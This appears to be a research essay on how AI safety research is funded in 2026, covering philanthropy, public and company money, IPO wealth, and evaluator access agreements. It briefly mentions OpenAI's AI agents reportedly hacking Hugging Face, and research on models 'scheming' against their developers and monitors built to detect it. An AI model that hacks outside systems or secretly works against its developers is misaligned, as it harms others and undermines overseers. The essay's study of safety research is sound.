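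Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports similar growth. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 is the sum of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more generally. Coefficient's figures are commitments, so grantees will spend some of the money in later years. For instance, Redwood Research is due more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due $68 million over three.

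Some dollars appear in the table twice. Coefficient helps fund BlueDot, the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. Even if Coefficient paid for everything BlueDot gives away, these overlaps would come to about $16 million, less than 1% of the total. Longview could add to the overlap, since it advises donors who may also give through other funds.

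Overlap among the donors matters more. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provided $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the other $34 million. Both also back Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz tentatively planned to put about $5 million into its first round. If all of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, who are married, the couple account for about 56% of the expected total. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down and SFF accepts may still be funded by Moskovitz, though different people will have judged the proposal.

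Much of the $1.85 billion doesn't pay for alignment research. Coefficient's fieldbuilding grants can go to courses, events, shared offices and career advice. BlueDot supports people changing careers, some of them into biosecurity. Astralis mostly funds work on governance and international cooperation. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its interests, including animal welfare, and the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme includes defences against biological threats. The amount left could be well under half of the total, but the published figures don't allow a proper estimate.

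### Who decides on the grants

Few people make these funding decisions. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (March 2026), Hazell guessed that 30 to 60 people in the world did this work. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. ARPA's computing office worked much the same way in the 1960s.

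Most of the money is also hard to apply for. The six funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient has open calls for certain purposes, and one of its teams takes broader applications, but it usually finds grantees through its own research. This could favour people the grantmakers already know, but it could also help a researcher with an unusual idea, who would need to persuade one or two people instead of a panel.

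Several decision-makers have worked for or advised more than one funder. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, also advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. The head of Schmidt's AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The 13 funders' opinions about what is worth funding are therefore probably not all independent.

### Public money

The best-known public programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025. Its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get cloud computing, and advice from the institute's alignment team.

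This money is only partly public. The UK AI Security Institute names 16 backers. Five are government bodies, including Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. Four are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Six are charities and investors, and the last is CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with both government and private funding.

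Most of the backers haven't said how much they gave, but OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's grant at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. That is roughly a fifth of the fund, so a study that classed all 60 projects as government-funded would be wrong about where much of the money came from.

CIFAR has committed $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects will each get $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. CIFAR's programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute now has 16 projects, including these four. ARIA has also joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others in a call for research on the safety of systems with many AI agents, worth up to $10 million in all.

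In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, working with the standards agency NIST. The program pays for university-led research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, robustness and assurance. Awards in the second cycle are worth about $1.5 million over one year, according to Manifund. Redwood Research will get about 23 times that amount from Coefficient each year. In Manso's model, terms as short as AI Forge's discourage exploration.

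These government programmes are small compared with the philanthropic money. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, and Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. In American university research as a whole, government pays for far more than nonprofit organisations do. Alignment research may be less of an exception than these figures suggest, because they exclude ordinary university grants and the salaries of the AI Security Institute's staff. But the institute says it is unlikely to run a programme like the Alignment Project again in 2026, while the largest private funder expects to nearly triple its commitments.

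Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that the gap exists because governments move more slowly than philanthropists and their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He sees philanthropy as building expertise that governments can hire later.

### Company money

Companies give outside researchers much less cash than philanthropists do. Besides OpenAI's $7.5 million, there is a $5 million fund from Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with human experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023. It had distributed most of that by the end of 2025 and now seems to be winding the fund down.

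In October 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, committed computing that it values at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than the whole first round of the Alignment Project. Grant holders can use the computing only to run experiments, whereas they could also use cash to hire people. Because NVIDIA sells what it is giving away, the support may cost the company less than its stated value.

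Company teams probably spend far more than any of this, but they mostly don't publish their budgets. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in alignment but gives no figure. Without these budgets, it is impossible to say who pays for most alignment research. If companies spent $1 billion a year on it, Coefficient's share of the combined total would be 35% instead of 54%, and lower still if much of Coefficient's money goes to other things.

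Nelson and Arrow's argument partly applies to alignment research. A company captures some of the value of this research, since customers will pay more for a model that does what they ask. It captures less of the value of preventing a disaster that would mostly hurt other people, or of a theoretical result that its competitors can use. OpenAI describes a similar division of labour, which also suits it as a company that controls access to the models. Its own teams concentrate on work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, and it says outsiders are better placed to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans.

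### How much depends on the value of AI companies

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

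These sums change quickly. Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The founders' pledge therefore gained about $19 billion on paper that day, ten times what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in all of 2026, and it could lose as much in a bad week.

How much the OpenAI Foundation can give in the long run depends on what OpenAI is worth. The foundation doesn't have to wait for OpenAI to go public to make grants, and by late September it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes. OpenAI has not gone public. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and the expected date slipped to 2027 (Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO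 to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company now expects to list in the first half of that year. It also reports that OpenAI has lowered the valuation it is seeking in its current fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the two listings would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually, and 5% of that would match everything the 13 funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Nobody knows whether that much will go to the field. Anthropic's staff may prefer global health or animal welfare, and when Smith asked how large Coefficient might become, Berger replied that it had "basically no idea what the future would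 bring".

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026, in *The Next Web*) argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Its example is Redwood Research. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyse the incident. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025.

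The example shows less dependence than Stan suggests. The funder made that grant a year before Anthropic listed, and its money had come mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The 2026 amounts in Manifund's table also predate the listing, so none of them can have come from selling shares in it, although some donors may already have owned shares in AI companies or sold them privately.

Her argument is stronger for the next few years. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly because it expects new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use those donors' money well. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If AI shares fell sharply before the new donors arrived, these organisations would have bigger payrolls and fewer potential funders when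 their current grants ran out.

The link between research funding and the value of AI companies may not be bad overall. Shares in these companies will probably be worth most when AI is advancing fastest, which is when alignment research may be most urgent. The worry is that a serious accident could lower the companies' value and shrink research funding just as more people wanted the research done.

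### Rules meant to protect independence

Some funders have rules to keep this wealth from influencing their decisions. Coefficient makes grants and also invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would keep a stake in them. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. Coefficient adopted the rule because it also funds work on AI policy and doesn't want to profit from companies that the policy would affect. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so it may be giving up a large return.

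The rule covers profits from Coefficient's own investments, but a funder may also want to please future donors. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two main organisations likely to channel the new money. Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Still, its grantmakers might hesitate to fund harsh criticism of Anthropic, whose staff could soon double Coefficient's budget. Giving away shares wouldn't prevent this, though there is no evidence that it has happened.

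Astralis has a stricter rule and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors and says no single donor dominates. As Manifund describes it, the rule doesn't mention people who have invested in AI companies without working for them, so Astralis could still receive some AI wealth. The rule also bars Astralis from what may become the field's largest source of money. Astralis plans to grant $100 million in 2027, about the same as it expects to mobilise in 2026.

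The Alignment Project accepts company money but leaves a government institute in charge of choosing projects. OpenAI says its grant didn't influence the selection process and only paid for more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. Applicants wrote those proposals before OpenAI announced its grant, so they can't have been responding to it. Applicants to a later round could take the companies' interests into account, and a company that disliked the results could decline to pay again.

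Having several funders makes a grantee less vulnerable to one funder's change of mind. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters, including Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and the Frontier Model Forum's fund, and presents this mix as a way to stay independent. But Moskovitz now pays for part of SFF's grants as well as most of Coefficient's, and the Forum's fund is running out. FAR.AI, which received money from SFF in 2025, also sat on a panel that gave SFF non-binding opinions on disputed grants in 2026. In a field this small, it is hard to find expert advisers who have no connection to the funder.

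## Does the funding shape which alignment problems get studied?

If alignment research works like the other fields, established researchers would mostly stay close to their old problems, while newcomers would go where there are funded positions. Companies would publish most on problems that affect their products. Funders who let one or two experts decide would back more unusual projects than a review panel would. Whoever controls the models and computing power would influence the choice of problems more than the size of a grant suggests. There seems to be no study of alignment funding that uses a lottery or a funding cut-off, so the evidence comes from paper counts, grant announcements and the terms of a few agreements.

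### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts topics in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They split credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

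By this measure, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies weren't neglecting safety in general. They concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did nearly all the recent work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues worry most about what happens after a model's release, when people rely on it for medical advice or grow attached to it. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight risky uses and problems, and found those words in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

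| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The gap comes from medicine and misinformation. Without those two rows, the companies' share is slightly higher than the universities', at 3.5% against 3.2%. Companies published on factual and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, which would be expected if they favour problems that customers notice. Universities might publish more on medicine regardless of who funds them, because many have medical schools. The table also includes papers that have little to do with safety. Only 26% of the medical papers counted as safety research, and the rest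 could include work such as summarising hospital notes.

Neither group had any papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The source of the money can't explain a gap that both groups share, but access to data might. Companies can see how people use their models over months, but universities mostly can't, much as with social media.

Companies may also study these problems without publishing the results. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. A count of papers can't show whether a company is ignoring a topic or studying it privately.

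Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of released products on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harm. That philosophy doesn't obviously come from company interests, since some researchers and donors worried about catastrophe long before companies sold chatbots. The paper counts don't separate the two causes. They also leave out nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, so they can't show whether philanthropic and company money produce different mixes of topics.

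### Counting grants by topic

A July 2026 dataset compares grant funding across AI safety research with the number of preprints on each topic, counted by keyword search. It lists 79 grants worth $764 million in total. Its compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The compiler also finds that interpretability drew only $1.04 million in grants, although papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025.

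The first claim depends on counting government and philanthropic money differently. The dataset has $339 million from governments, much of it in programme budgets as announced, such as Canada's C$50 million over five years. It includes only the philanthropic grants that the compiler could list individually. Its total for Coefficient Giving across all years is $177 million, about half of what Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone. Coefficient's commitments for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, more than the dataset's government total for all years. Government spending grew quickly once several countries had set up safety institutes, but it doesn't seem to have overtaken philanthropy.

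The interpretability figure mostly reflects how the dataset labels grants. More than half the money, about $410 million, went to field-building or has no specific topic. A general grant to an organisation with an interpretability team could easily be in that group. Ohio State's *Event Recap* describes a 2026 call from Schmidt Sciences that offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for interpretability methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour. One award at the top of that range would nearly equal the dataset's total for interpretability.

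In the dataset, interpretability has an estimated 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict at the field's average rate. Another $40 million or so in funding would close that gap. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million from investors, which the dataset records separately from grants because investors want a return. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ interpretability researchers, but neither company publishes what it spends on them. The figures therefore don't show that interpretability grew without money.

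Grants for evaluation, meaning tests of what models can and will do, went from nothing before 2024 to $97 million, nearly all of it within two years. But $66 million of that is for public bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union. The dataset counts all of this as evaluation funding, although the Canadian programme also pays for other kinds of safety research.

The dataset is more useful for studying reinforcement learning from human feedback, a topic that grew with no grants listed under its name. This method trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and companies then used it to turn raw language models into products. The number of preprints on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The keywords are broad, but such a large rise suggests that commercial usefulness can increase research on a topic far more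 than grants can.

Companies have also funded outside research through targeted calls. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. The calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, and the first three were mainly about misuse. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that looks for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, won money to build monitors for it. This suggests selection, because the fund was paying a specialist to continue its existing line of work.

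### Places for newcomers

The earlier evidence suggests that funding should affect newcomers most, and many people want to enter this field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder and also supports much of the field the article criticises.

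Whoever chooses the mentors for a programme with so many applicants can influence research direction without persuading anyone to change their interests. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and 200 of them prefer to work on interpretability. If 60 of the places are with interpretability mentors, the programme can fill them all with people who already wanted to work on it. Interpretability then gets 60% of the newcomers, although only 20% of applicants preferred it.

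Other training grants leave the topic more open. In January 2025, Coefficient gave about $1 million to ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that technical alignment jobs require. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the grant's description, which names no particular alignment problem. A grant like that increases the number of people available for alignment work, and their next employer has more say over what they study.

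Some rejected applicants probably find another way into the field, and others stay in ordinary machine learning. MATS could learn how much difference admission makes by tracking for a few years the applicants just above and just below its cut-off.

Newcomers can also change what established researchers study. In 2024, language model researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote about why academics in their field were taking up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms in detail. They attributed this partly to demand from students: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If they are right, a fellowship for a young researcher could affect a professor's choice of topic more than a grant to the professor would.

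Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers connected with them. Transformer reports his opinion but no test of it. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own work on the subject, so large companies don't all favour it. Companies can also change their research priorities faster than students can retrain.

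The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports a two-year, $412,500 grant to make AI agents safer and more reliable. Judging by Myers's results, grants of this size are more likely to attract people who already work on similar problems than to draw people from distant topics. FAR.AI's programme for academics and independent researchers, described in *Grantmaking*, relies even more on selecting people. It has $12 million from Coefficient but considers only people whom established experts have nominated, because it lacks the staff to assess everyone.

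### Do funders avoid ambitious research?

The interpretability researcher Dan Braun argued in 2026 that the typical AI safety researcher should be much more ambitious, and that jobs and funding discourage this. He wanted more work on fundamental problems that, if solved, would greatly improve people's ability to control AI. His examples included the theory of deep learning and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers.

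Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, since AI companies push their staff towards whatever matters to the companies now. He was less convinced about funding, and he doubted that more ambition would help. He thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field, because it took up people who could have done something else, and its ambitious mood had made the research worse. So part of the disagreement was about which research is good, and a funder who shares Shlegeris's opinion could turn down an ambitious project without being timid.

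Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient, could quickly think of about $40 million in grants from the previous year for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger guarantees of safety. He counted only grants to people who wanted to reduce the risk from misaligned AI and knew the field's literature well. The total was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends in a year, about 11% of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025, and about 4% of what it expects to commit in 2026.

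Nadeau himself said that this didn't settle whether funders discourage ambition, and that Coefficient wanted to spend more. The figure shows that money was available for one kind of ambitious work, but we can't tell from it how many people never proposed such work because they expected a rejection. The evidence on the NIH has the same gap.

Braun thought the difficulty was mostly practical, because an ambitious proposal often has no milestones that a funder could check within a year or two. Another participant guessed that only a few dozen people could judge such proposals properly, and that most of them had favourite research directions. So although a bold idea may need to convince only one grantmaker, there may be no grantmaker it can convince.

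Pay may be a bigger obstacle than grants. Braun thought someone doing this kind of work could earn more than ten times as much at an AI company for less ambitious research. Stern's biologists accepted a pay cut of 20–30% for independence, but people who value independence as much as they did might not accept a cut of 90%.

### A $160 million bet

Coefficient made a much larger grant in July 2026, committing $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that had started a month earlier. That amount is four times Nadeau's figure for a year of mathematical work. Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

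Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment research and to combine that research with careful experiments. It says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it will either make progress towards alignment that people can be more confident in, or find evidence of why alignment is hard. A funder that accepts the second outcome tolerates failure to some degree, as Manso's theory recommends.

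The terms mostly fit the theory too. Resolution gets $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, not on its results. But Coefficient is the only initial funder, and Resolution plans to raise larger sums from others once it has demonstrated success, so it has a reason to look for early results even if Coefficient never asks for them. The announcement doesn't specify how long the money has to last, which matters a great deal in Manso's model.

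It is hard to say whether Coefficient steered anyone here. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation, which must therefore have happened by about the end of May, before Resolution launched. The founders may have had a fixed plan and found someone to pay for it, or the plan may have grown because the money was there. The effect on the people Resolution hires could be clearer. It offers much higher pay than universities and nonprofits usually do, though without shares like those at AI companies. It is recruiting both theorists and engineers. A theorist who left another field to join, or an engineer who turned down an AI company to do so, would be a case of entry into the field.

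One commitment of this size can change the mix of problems the field studies, even if Coefficient's other grants stay the same. It also makes the use of a lot of money depend on one organisation's judgment. Resolution will pass some of the money on to other researchers but describes that share as small.

### What outside evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators may depend on AI companies more for access than for money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

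Under an older agreement, Anthropic could veto a METR review or remove any part of it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto could still make reviewers more careful about what they write.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms in October. A METR team now has much the same access as an employee, and Anthropic can't stop it from publishing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

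Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI signed in November were much more restrictive, as NPR points out in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

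| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's | What four agreed questions require |
| Can the company block publication? | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| What can the company remove? | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Can the evaluator say that the company removed something? | Yes, and whether findings depended on it | Yes, and how it affects the conclusions |

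Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

The first results from Anthropic are mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can see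 METR's conclusion, but they can't check the estimate or use the data to study another question.

Access terms affect which questions evaluators ask as well as what they publish. Someone with an employee's access can notice something odd and follow it up, but at OpenAI, a team that notices something outside its agreed questions may have to negotiate for more access first. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had already set out four areas it wanted assessors to test, so the arrangement partly resembles a targeted call.

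The funding probably hasn't pulled Apollo Research away from its usual work, since *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the project builds on earlier studies of scheming that Apollo did with OpenAI. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but at first only within one large training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which is short for a project that might need to change direction. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation.

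### Company review and self-publishing

Researchers employed by AI companies have less freedom to publish than these evaluators. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. He said the process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on." Although this is one anonymous person's account of one company, it is unusually direct evidence that publication rules affect which problems researchers choose, because they drop projects they expect never to publish.

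Many researchers at nonprofits put their work straight online, avoiding both company lawyers and academic referees. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when new models appear so often. Researchers outside universities gave other reasons to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Some told him they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

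The source of the money partly explains this habit of self-publishing. Academics need papers in recognised venues for jobs and promotion, while a donor who knows the field can read a blog post and judge it. Self-publishing should make it easier to change topic, since nobody has to persuade referees in a new specialty, but it also removes the check those referees provide. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of language by computer, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't take part in the field's usual conferences.

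### Free computing for open models

In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning (further training) existing models. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists topics the company finds promising but invites other ideas.

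The tool itself suits some questions better than others. Two topics on the list are whether safeguards survive when someone retrains a model to remove them, and why training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly in general. A researcher can study both by fine-tuning models many times, so free credits could cover much of the cost. The credits would be of little use to a theorist, or to someone who wants to study how millions of people use a chatbot.

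Suppose a doctoral student likes two projects equally, and each needs $40,000 of computing. One involves fine-tuning an open model, and the other involves a closed model that Tinker doesn't offer. Her salary is the same either way, but Tinker credits make the first project free, and she can't afford the second. The choice would still be her own, and she would probably describe it that way.

Thinking Machines had recently released open-weight models, so it benefits if researchers find ways to make such models safer. The list also includes work that could embarrass the company, such as measuring the greatest harm a determined attacker could do with a released model. Open models also let outsiders check each other's experiments, which they often can't do with closed ones. The credits are likely to increase research on open models, but that research may partly make up for the research that companies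 with closed models don't allow.

### Would AI-company wealth narrow the agenda?

If Anthropic's founders and employees give away much of their wealth, they could soon become the largest source of money for organisations that judge Anthropic's work. Some people in the field worry that this would unintentionally narrow research. The donors share colleagues, advisers and a financial interest in the company's success, so many might prefer to fund evaluations and alignment research that fit its plans, and give less to groups that want binding limits on AI development. This could happen without donors telling grantees what to conclude, just as the drug company in Holman and Bruner's model never asks anyone to change a method.

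In a hypothetical example, ten organisations have $10 million a year each, and five of them want binding limits. New donors bring another $100 million and give 80% of it to the other five. The five that want binding limits now have $70 million between them instead of $50 million, so none has lost funding. But their share of the money has fallen from 50% to 35%, and the field's research direction has changed.

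One reply is that thousands of employees won't agree on what to fund, and some already disagree with their employer. Another is that they may have held their views before they had any money, since people who worry about AI and think that building it carefully is the best response are more likely to join Anthropic. If so, the company would only have made them rich enough to act on what they already believed. Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook, has funded many of the same kinds of organisation.

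That reply makes the donors seem more sincere, but it doesn't widen the range of problems studied. A field funded mostly by people who believe in one strategy will probably do more research that suits that strategy, whatever their reasons for believing in it. Money from governments and from foundations with no AI wealth would do more to address the concern, if it grew fast enough. So would evaluators who publish unwelcome findings, as METR has done, though a rule against payment from the company being evaluated wouldn't by itself cover gifts from its shareholders.

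One critic has proposed testing whether, if the worry is right, wealth from Anthropic shares makes up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years, and organisations that recommend binding limits grow more slowly than the rest. Anthropic listed only in November, so 2026 could serve as a baseline.

The second test would be hard to interpret on its own. Organisations that want binding limits might grow slowly because they have fewer projects ready for funding, or quickly because politicians have become interested. Comparing what donors with and without AI shares give to the same organisations in the same year would be more informative. Even then, a difference would be evidence of selection, not steering.
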